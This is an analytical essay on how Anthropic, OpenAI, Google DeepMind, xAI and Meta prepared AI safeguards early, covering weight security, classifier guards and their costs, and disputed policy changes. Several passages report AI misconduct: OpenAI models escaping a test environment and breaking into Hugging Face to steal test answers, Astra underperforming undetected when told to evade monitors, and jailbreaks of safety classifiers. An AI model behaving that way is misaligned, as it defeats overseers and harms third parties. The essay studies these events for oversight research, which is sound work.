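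Karnofsky credits the policy with a level of jailbreak resistance that Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have reached. In his account, this took more than research. People across the company had to build the classifiers into live systems, keep them cheap to run, and deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked. The company also had to get the cloud partners that sell its models to run the same protections. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared public goal, and the responsible scaling officer met regularly with the departments to keep them working toward it. This kind of coordination is hard to rush once a model is finished, which is a good argument for starting early, whatever one thinks about incentives.

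He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He had advised on the policy since 2024 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on it, so he is judging his own project. Anthropic also cites ASL-3 as evidence that the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. Both claims are plausible, but nobody outside the company can check what it would have done without the policy.

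### Security and the limits on outbound data

Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic tries to protect its model weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted hacking by states. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reported adding more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers block software that is not on an approved list. Changes to sensitive code need a cryptographic signature and sometimes extra reviewers, and Claude helps check the routine ones. At the time, 5.2 percent of employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent Anthropic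 had expected to need.

Most of these controls are common practice at security-conscious organisations. Anthropic thought one was more unusual, a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems where the weights are stored. Such a limit can work because the weights are far larger than the text a model sends to its users.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second. Stealing the weights would then take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Over an unrestricted gigabit connection, which carries up to 125 megabytes a second, it would take about four and a half hours.

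The limit makes the thief stay in the system for 23 days, during which security staff can notice the unusual traffic and block it. If nobody is watching, the limit only slows the theft. A thief could cut the time to about six days by storing each number in the weights with a quarter of the digits, though the model would lose some quality. If ten routes out of the system each had their own limit of 1 megabyte a second, a thief who used all of them would need a little over two days. The company therefore has to know every route and limit their combined rate.

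When Anthropic began setting limits on outgoing data, it found that it didn't know well enough how data was flowing out of its systems. It called the limits a "forcing function" because setting them required it to find out, and it says this work also improved its ability to detect intruders. The limits were in place by May 2025, but Anthropic described them as preliminary. They were meant to make it very difficult for a thief to get the model weights out undetected. Anthropic expected to reach that point but hadn't yet.

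Karnofsky calls the security result mixed. He thinks the policy helpfully led Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills faster. He is less sure that Anthropic was right to concentrate on theft of the weights, and particularly on outbound limits. He worries that the company spent too little on many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. A published standard gets a company to work on what the standard covers, and a company that starts early has to guess what will matter when it decides where to spend its money.

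He also reported that people at the company disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required preventing even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believed that Anthropic probably met this less demanding standard even without the outbound limits.

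### A footnote changed eight days before launch

Anthropic settled the disagreement in favour of the lower bar by rewriting a footnote in its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that the company must reduce | Most insider risk | Risk from insiders with no access, even temporary, to systems that process the weights |
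| Insiders left out of the standard | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | All insiders whom a state has compromised, and anyone who has access to those systems or can request it |

Version 2.2 calls the people in this last group "sophisticated" insiders, but the word refers only to their access. An employee with no special skill at theft counts as sophisticated if they can request temporary access to a machine that runs the model.

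Anthropic called the change a minor revision and argued in the changelog to version 2.2 that the dangers in question didn't justify protection against these insiders. Its weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The company thought too few employees could steal a model to make much difference. For its lower threshold on AI research, it was mainly worried about an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

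Critics noticed the change within a day of the launch and asked why Anthropic would lower the standard a week before it came into force if its security already met it. They also objected that Anthropic hadn't said how many employees had the relevant access, which could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so the critics argued that a company that can't stop an employee with access may not be able to stop the criminals it still promises to stop. They added that the same standard would have to protect much more capable models, up to the next threshold, and those would be far more valuable to steal.

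Anthropic's two-person rule partly addresses the point about hackers, since a thief who takes over one account still needs a second person's approval. The point about future models is stronger, because the company's reasons for lowering the standard concern the dangers at the bottom of the range that ASL-3 covers and become less convincing as models approach the top.

Anthropic may have met the old standard anyway, or it may have used stopgaps until the new one took effect. It has published nothing that rules out either the innocent explanation or the suspicious one. In both cases, by building the protections early, the company learned in detail which requirements would be hardest to meet while it could still change them. Starting sooner and requiring less both shorten the wait for a safeguard, and Anthropic did both within the same few months.

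The new wording raised another problem because Anthropic's weights also sit in its cloud providers' data centres, as Habryka (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic still promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought it a big stretch to count a provider's employees as Anthropic's "insiders". On this reading, Anthropic had promised to protect its weights even from people at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and probably couldn't do so. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. An Anthropic employee defending the policy online treated such attacks as outside its scope. But he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and after asking around he couldn't explain why the footnote was worded differently.

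The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that by May 2025 the company had dropped another promise, which concerned early preparation. In 2023, Anthropic had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give warning of the next level. Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because thresholds don't naturally fall into a single series of levels, and it promised instead to review all of them whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests.

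Lovely's broader complaint was that Anthropic decides for itself whether it is complying, and that the only penalty for breaking the policy is damage to its reputation. The company answered that it can't change the policy at will, because its board has to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. That requirement makes careless changes less likely, but it does little to prevent a change that the company's leaders consider reasonable and that also makes the next launch easier.

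### Writing the sabotage report anyway

Anthropic used a similar approach for its entry-level threshold on AI research. This threshold required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic had already put that security in place for Opus 4 because of the weapons threshold.

By late 2025, an honest declaration that a model had crossed the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to add a document, and it had already practised writing one in its pilot report on Opus 4. Anthropic promised sabotage risk reports when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. When it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, it also said it had determined that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, though it was finding a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out.

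Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not, but still did much of what reaching the threshold would have required. That conclusion rested partly on a survey of the company's own staff. Someone who distrusted it could still read the report and judge the risk directly, so a wrong conclusion would have done less harm than usual.

Formally crossing the threshold would still have made some difference. Anthropic had voluntarily promised to write a report, but crossing the threshold would have required it to show that the risks were acceptable. If the report's findings had been bad, the company would have been under pressure to act, but that requirement wouldn't have applied to a model it had officially placed below the threshold. A report is also a fairly easy safeguard to prepare early. It takes up skilled staff's time, but it doesn't require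 turning away customers or building new computing infrastructure. Anthropic's willingness to write one is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would volunteer for a safeguard that slows its research every day.

Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks later but continued to report on sabotage, because its new policy has a separate threshold for high-stakes sabotage. According to Williams and Freund, the company has to explain what a model at that threshold can do and how it monitors the model.

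## Have other developers prepared safeguards early?

OpenAI prepared safeguards early, at least those that apply to customers' use of its models, and its documents are detailed enough to date most of the steps. Google DeepMind seems to have done something similar but has published less about it. Outsiders have less reason to think that xAI and Meta prepared early. As with Anthropic, nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

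### OpenAI tried out its biology safeguards on weaker models

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a High-capability model, but it lets the company decide when to start building the safeguards. OpenAI runs capability tests during training to get some warning.

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High capability threshold in biology, and it described its preparations in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Monitors on all its products that used frontier models blocked suspicious answers about biology, and human reviewers could then suspend accounts. OpenAI also hired people to attack the whole system. For the most sophisticated attacks, it paired biologists with experts in breaking models, because few people are good at both.

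OpenAI was already running early versions of these protections on models it judged to be below High, including o3, its leading reasoning model at the time. It said this had helped it improve the technical systems and "work out the kinks" in human review. OpenAI introduced the protections while it was still investing in laboratory studies of how much its models help novices, without waiting for the results.

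A month later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for the user. OpenAI said in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it was treating the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the same choice for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August, according to the *GPT-5* system card. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic weapons, praised the ChatGPT agent decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

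However, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, according to an outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*. OpenAI had released o3 in April as a model below High. Perhaps the new product's tools made it more dangerous than its scores suggested. OpenAI may also have found it easier to say "we can't rule this out" once it had working safeguards. We would expect this if the argument for early preparation is right, but it would also mean that a model of similar ability was on the market for three months under the lower label.

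The published preparations were weaker on security, which High also requires. In June 2025, OpenAI said it protected its model weights with access control, infrastructure hardening, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring. It gave the same list in December and in February 2026. The February version still referred to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", although it appeared in the system card for a different model. OpenAI may have improved its security a great deal in those eight months without publishing details that could help a thief, but outsiders can't tell from these documents.

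### Planning for High in cybersecurity

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that it judged the coding model to be below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". Its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. In December, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and that it would soon offer its strongest cybersecurity features to vetted defenders.

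The next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three main tests. In one of them, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again described the classification as a precaution.

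In its *Model Evaluation*, Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found the model "materially similar" to earlier ones. It didn't complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. This suggests that OpenAI applied the label early, though a company can't be sure of that at the time.

OpenAI said the safeguards took months of work, and it had already built much of the design. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether an answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI had used a similar two-stage system for biology with ChatGPT agent. It also tested the slower monitor on older models in December and January, before it had a model that it considered High. A developer that has built one such system can probably build the next more easily.

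For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also monitored accounts for suspicious behaviour and could send risky requests to a weaker model. Logged-in users could use the advanced features, but those who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity through the vetted access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. This let OpenAI restrict the most dangerous uses without excluding security professionals with legitimate reasons for them.

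The safeguards were ready in that they worked and OpenAI could switch them on, but they weren't especially hard to beat. In 1,375 hours of attacks on the monitor, outside testers found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it got through on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests. Anthropic's prototype classifiers had held out for more than twice as long as OpenAI's monitor, though the two companies tested different subjects under different rules.

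OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks didn't justify delaying the launch, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps. That decision may have been right, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, was judging safeguards that its own launch depended on.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after the launch, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required when its own staff used the model. A model with advanced hacking skills could do serious damage inside the company if it deceived its developers or sabotaged their research, so the framework called for protections against this when staff used such a model on a large scale.

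OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the system card, it called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version.

Nolan (2026) reported the reactions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already scored highest in the world on autonomy tests.

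The clause seems to have confused people before anyone had a stake in this model. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, an outside summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed these internal protections among the requirements for High in cybersecurity but added "probably". So OpenAI may really have meant the narrower rule. Even so, it published its interpretation on the day it released the model that the broader rule would have covered.

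OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each question. It treated the model as High on hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but treated autonomy as absent because it had no evidence that the model had the ability. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in the same system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The card also includes some evidence of autonomy. US government testers had watched the model make progress on difficult problems over tens of hours, and OpenAI saw signs of improved autonomy in the simulated attacks.

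OpenAI had its customer safeguards ready, but not its internal ones. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to support a formal case that internal use was safe. If OpenAI had accepted the Midas Project's interpretation, it would have had to hold the model back from large-scale internal use until it had better safeguards.

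This is close to what we would expect if the argument for early preparation is right. OpenAI adopted the less burdensome safeguards as a precaution but demanded more evidence before adopting the more burdensome ones. That doesn't prove bad faith. OpenAI considered misuse by customers the more urgent danger, which would also explain why it built safeguards against misuse first. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found little deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.3-Codex, although it also found the model better at sabotage than any model it had evaluated before.

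### The Hugging Face breach and Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed a breakout from one of its internal test environments. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale, and a stronger one that the company hadn't released. They used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), Nolan quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards from the February dispute were.

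OpenAI had some safeguards before the breach but didn't apply them everywhere. It later explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools. After the incident, it ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI was already using a suitable safeguard for its customers while running a more capable model internally without it.

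Nolan's sources thought the models had probably reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. OpenAI didn't say whether they had. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical for a different model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical.

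OpenAI was much less prepared for Critical than it had been for High. In April 2025, it had not yet specified what safeguards Critical would require, and sixteen months later it was still writing some of the rules while trying to follow them. It strengthened the isolation of its test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted saved copies of the model. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and held back some smaller experiments for longer. OpenAI said this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

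Work on the safeguards for customer use went more smoothly because OpenAI had been improving them with each launch since February. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first announcement, and initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

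OpenAI declared the higher threshold before its safeguards were ready, which a developer concerned only with avoiding delay might not have done. But its models had just broken into another company, and reporters were asking whether it had already crossed the threshold. Denying that Astra was dangerous would have been unusually risky that month. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will be candid under public pressure, but weaker evidence of what it would do without that pressure.

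Safeguards prepared early can also become outdated. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. This may not matter much yet, because Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in ordinary testing. But a monitor built for one model may not work as well on the next.

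### Google DeepMind builds in a warning

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. An alert means that a later version of the model might reach the level, so the company should start preparing safeguards early.

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's alert for the first cybersecurity level. The company concluded that the model hadn't reached that level, but it began testing more often and sped up its work on protections. In August, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, after the model had set off the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that the model had reached the critical level, but it added protections at launch as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar decision with Claude Opus 4, as had OpenAI with ChatGPT agent.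 The three decisions came within about ten weeks of each other.

Google DeepMind's public account is less useful for judging how strong the protections were, and it doesn't show how long they had been ready. Documentation has also lagged behind releases. People could use an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks before the company published a model card.

The Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 extend the same idea. An alert still works only if the company runs good tests and its staff act on the results. But admitting that a model has set off an alert is easier than admitting that it has reached a critical level, because the alert only commits the company to more work.

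### xAI and Meta

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and released it in August. The final framework relied heavily on how models behave. For example, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in twenty requests for restricted information. A rule like this has an advantage over a capability threshold, since the company can't avoid it by arguing that its model isn't dangerous enough. It does nothing, however, to make the company prepare stronger protections as its models improve.

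xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. The model card followed on 20 August, six weeks later. In it, xAI described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. It is hard to know how much of this protection was in place on the first day, but customers certainly had the model before the public had any account of its safeguards. xAI also asserted that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, but it published little to support this.

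Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, committed the company to withhold a model that reached its High threshold until Meta had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one that reached Critical. Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models that April. It also offered separate guard models that filter dangerous inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloaded Llama could choose not to use them, so building a classifier early does little to help a developer that publishes weights.

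Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts from their own test environments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic's early preparation for misuse evidently didn't prevent such breakouts.

### Where developers prepare early

| Case | Prepared in advance | Switched on | Missing or unclear |
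|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Monitoring and blocking, tried on o3 | July 2025, with ChatGPT agent | Public detail about weight security |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Two-stage monitor, tested on older models | February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex | Internal protections against a misaligned model |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Customer safeguards, improved since February | August and September 2026, for Astra | A standard for the research environment before the trigger |
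| Google DeepMind, weapons | Work after early warnings | August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | How long the protections were ready, and their strength |
| xAI, biology and chemistry | Unclear | Filters reported in August 2025, six weeks after Grok 4 | Any safety report at launch |
| Meta, published weights | Optional guard models | At the user's discretion | Control over the model after release |

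All the clear cases of early activation involve protections added around a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls. Such protections are unusually easy to prepare. OpenAI could try its biology monitors on o3 and its cybersecurity monitor on GPT-5.2, fix the problems, and move the finished system to a more dangerous model. It could also reuse the two-stage design for another subject.

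The classifiers also affect only some customers, since most people never ask about viruses or network intrusions, and OpenAI could offer vetted access to many who have good reason to ask. But a rule that isolates every training run from the internet affects the company's own researchers, including those building the next model. OpenAI imposed its strictest such rules only after the Hugging Face breach and its findings about Astra, and it had to stop work to do so.

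Developers have good reasons to say little about security, so a thin public record doesn't prove that they started late. There are also few cases, and a company that prepared badly has less reason to publish its history. But even Anthropic, the clearest exception, had only preliminary limits on outgoing data when it launched Claude Opus 4, though its classifiers were already running.

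## How cheap can a ready safeguard be to run?

A finished safeguard removes the wait for a new model, but the developer still pays for it every month it stays on. In the earlier made-up example, a fully prepared developer would still deny that its model had reached the threshold if the safeguard cost much more than $4 million a month. Classifier guards have the best published cost figures, and those figures have fallen quickly.

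### How developers build a classifier guard

Anthropic's method, Constitutional Classifiers, starts with a written list, or constitution, of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list in Anthropic's January 2025 paper includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list keeps the classifier from treating all chemistry as forbidden.

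A language model without refusal training then writes many requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and disguise some as jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. They add ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifier, which is also a language model, on the whole collection to tell harmful content from harmless. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples.

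The 2025 system had two filters. One checked the user's request. The other scored the answer as the model wrote it, so users didn't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked. At each word or part of a word, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate passed a limit.

The developer chooses that limit. A stricter limit blocks more of the dangerous answers but also more of the harmless ones, so a guard's refusal rate is partly a business decision.

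### What the 2025 system cost

Anthropic's early prototype withstood attack but was far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. About 183 people took an active part, and none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

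Anthropic then rebuilt the guard, expanding the list of permitted content and basing the classifiers on a smaller model. It set limits in advance on how many extra refusals the guard could cause. On one public set of longer conversations, for example, the guard could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point. Within those limits, Anthropic chose the settings that caught the most attacks.

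Anthropic tested the new version of its classifiers on thousands of machine-generated attacks built around ten questions about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack that it had kept out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic estimated that figure from the price of processing sampled queries, assuming an efficient setup, and did not measure it in a live product.

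This version covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the same method to the prototype's longer list, the guard wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The two refusal rates aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that covering more subjects leads to more wrong refusals.

### A much cheaper successor

In January 2026, Anthropic described a system that spends very little on conversations that are obviously harmless. It developed the system in three steps:

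1. It replaced the separate filters with a single classifier that judges each answer together with the question. This was harder to beat but cost 50 percent more to run.
2. It put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the stronger one.
3. It replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes.

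The probe adds almost no computation because it uses internal values that the model has to compute anyway. In an example Anthropic gave using open models, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores. A high probe score leads only to a second check, so Anthropic could let the probe flag exchanges freely without annoying many customers.

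Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025, without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries.

| System | Computing, relative to the earlier classifiers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers, separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.038% |
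| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the earlier classifiers' compute, not the model's. If the earlier classifiers added about 23.7 percent to the model's compute, the new ones add about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1 percent if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run.

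Anthropic's summary also says that the refusal rate fell 87 percent from the original system's 0.38 percent. But the earlier classifiers in the table already had a rate of only 0.073 percent, so most of that improvement came before the new design, which mainly reduced the computing needed.

The system's lower compute use doesn't seem to have weakened its protection. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier classifiers. A rate based on one success is very uncertain, but nobody got the system to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

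Google DeepMind has had similar savings. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with an equally capable model could double serving costs. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and passed only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the company's cheaper models. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide. The probes did little against attackers who kept adapting.

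Some monitors take more computing power to run. When OpenAI released Astra, it began checking all uses of the model that involved tools for signs that the model itself was misbehaving. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, OpenAI said this took significant computing power.

### Costs outside the computing bill

An average refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused, and a biologist may run into the filter every day. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its quick method of retraining classifiers against new attacks raised the share of questions they wrongly blocked in a graduate-level biology set from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The company thought it could fix this by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology.

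Anthropic's staff also have to review each customer that applies for an exemption, checking its legitimacy, compliance with company policies and security practices. The company then has to watch for stolen credentials, because an exempt account is worth stealing. It also pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on forums and black markets.

The safeguard has to run everywhere the model does, including on other companies' clouds. This is easy to get wrong even in-house. Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Skipping those chats saved a trivial amount of computing, so the more likely cause is that nobody had checked every route to the model. Checking every route takes staff time, which overhead figures don't include.

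Keeping records can be an even greater burden. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days, because some attacks only become visible across many conversations and accounts. The rule also covered business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, including those who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may hold their data.

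Anthropic spent part of the summer designing an alternative with more than 100 customers and the three cloud companies. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems send any warnings to the customers' staff. Customers pay for the storage. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention. OpenAI had introduced a similar storage policy a month earlier, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

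So even after accepting a threshold, a developer may loosen a safeguard because it is expensive to run. Anthropic did so openly and for a limited time, but a developer could also do it quietly by raising the score at which a classifier blocks an answer.

### When ordinary requests look dangerous

The early biology filters were cheap to run partly because they blocked little. Few people need the steps for making a weapon, and requests for them are usually worded differently from ordinary ones. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Kramár and colleagues noted that harmful requests closely resemble common defensive ones, and somewhat resemble requests for ordinary programming help, which are even more common.

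For Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network, because a classifier can't determine who authorised it. It allows much low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin. It intends to allow benign work, such as debugging, but the safety margin blocks some of that too.

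Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the model's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of queries in the January paper, but the difference is probably large. When the safeguards trigger, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a false alarm inconveniences the customer less than a refusal would.

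Outside testers saw interruptions at higher rates than the average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI report, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8 percent of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

The guard's failures can also disrupt service and lead to more false alarms. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the reported bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that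 weaker models could also do, but it still trained a stricter classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In the month before launch, it had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem.

In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme to be interrupted less often. Anthropic has opened one of the programme's tiers to individuals, such as independent researchers and people who look for software flaws on their own.

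Anthropic's biology filters also came to affect many more questions. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June 2026 it was no longer sure that this was enough. Its models had become useful for real laboratory research, and it was worried about well-funded groups as well as amateurs. It therefore launched Fable 5 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model.

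Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. In the earlier formula's terms, the company accepted a higher running cost to avoid a delay cost. It then rewrote the constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

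The subject a filter covers therefore matters less than how much of that subject it has to cover. As models become more capable, more ordinary professional work becomes potentially dangerous, and a filter has to block more of it. Broad filters may also attract more attacks. In 2025, Anthropic expected few people to look for jailbreaks, partly because its classifiers affected so few uses. A cybersecurity filter gives criminals a financial reason to break it, and it may also give frustrated programmers a reason to try.

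### Security changes everyday work

A company can switch on a filter for one product on the day of release, with little effect on the people training the next model. If customers complain, the company can adjust the settings.

Security affects the company's own staff, including those whose work has nothing to do with the dangerous capability. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026 and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. An engineer who needs a connection presumably now has to justify it. Anthropic's safety roadmap says that many of its goals, including security, will need "large company-wide efforts" by people in many departments. A classifier needs such an effort while the company builds it, but much less once it is running.

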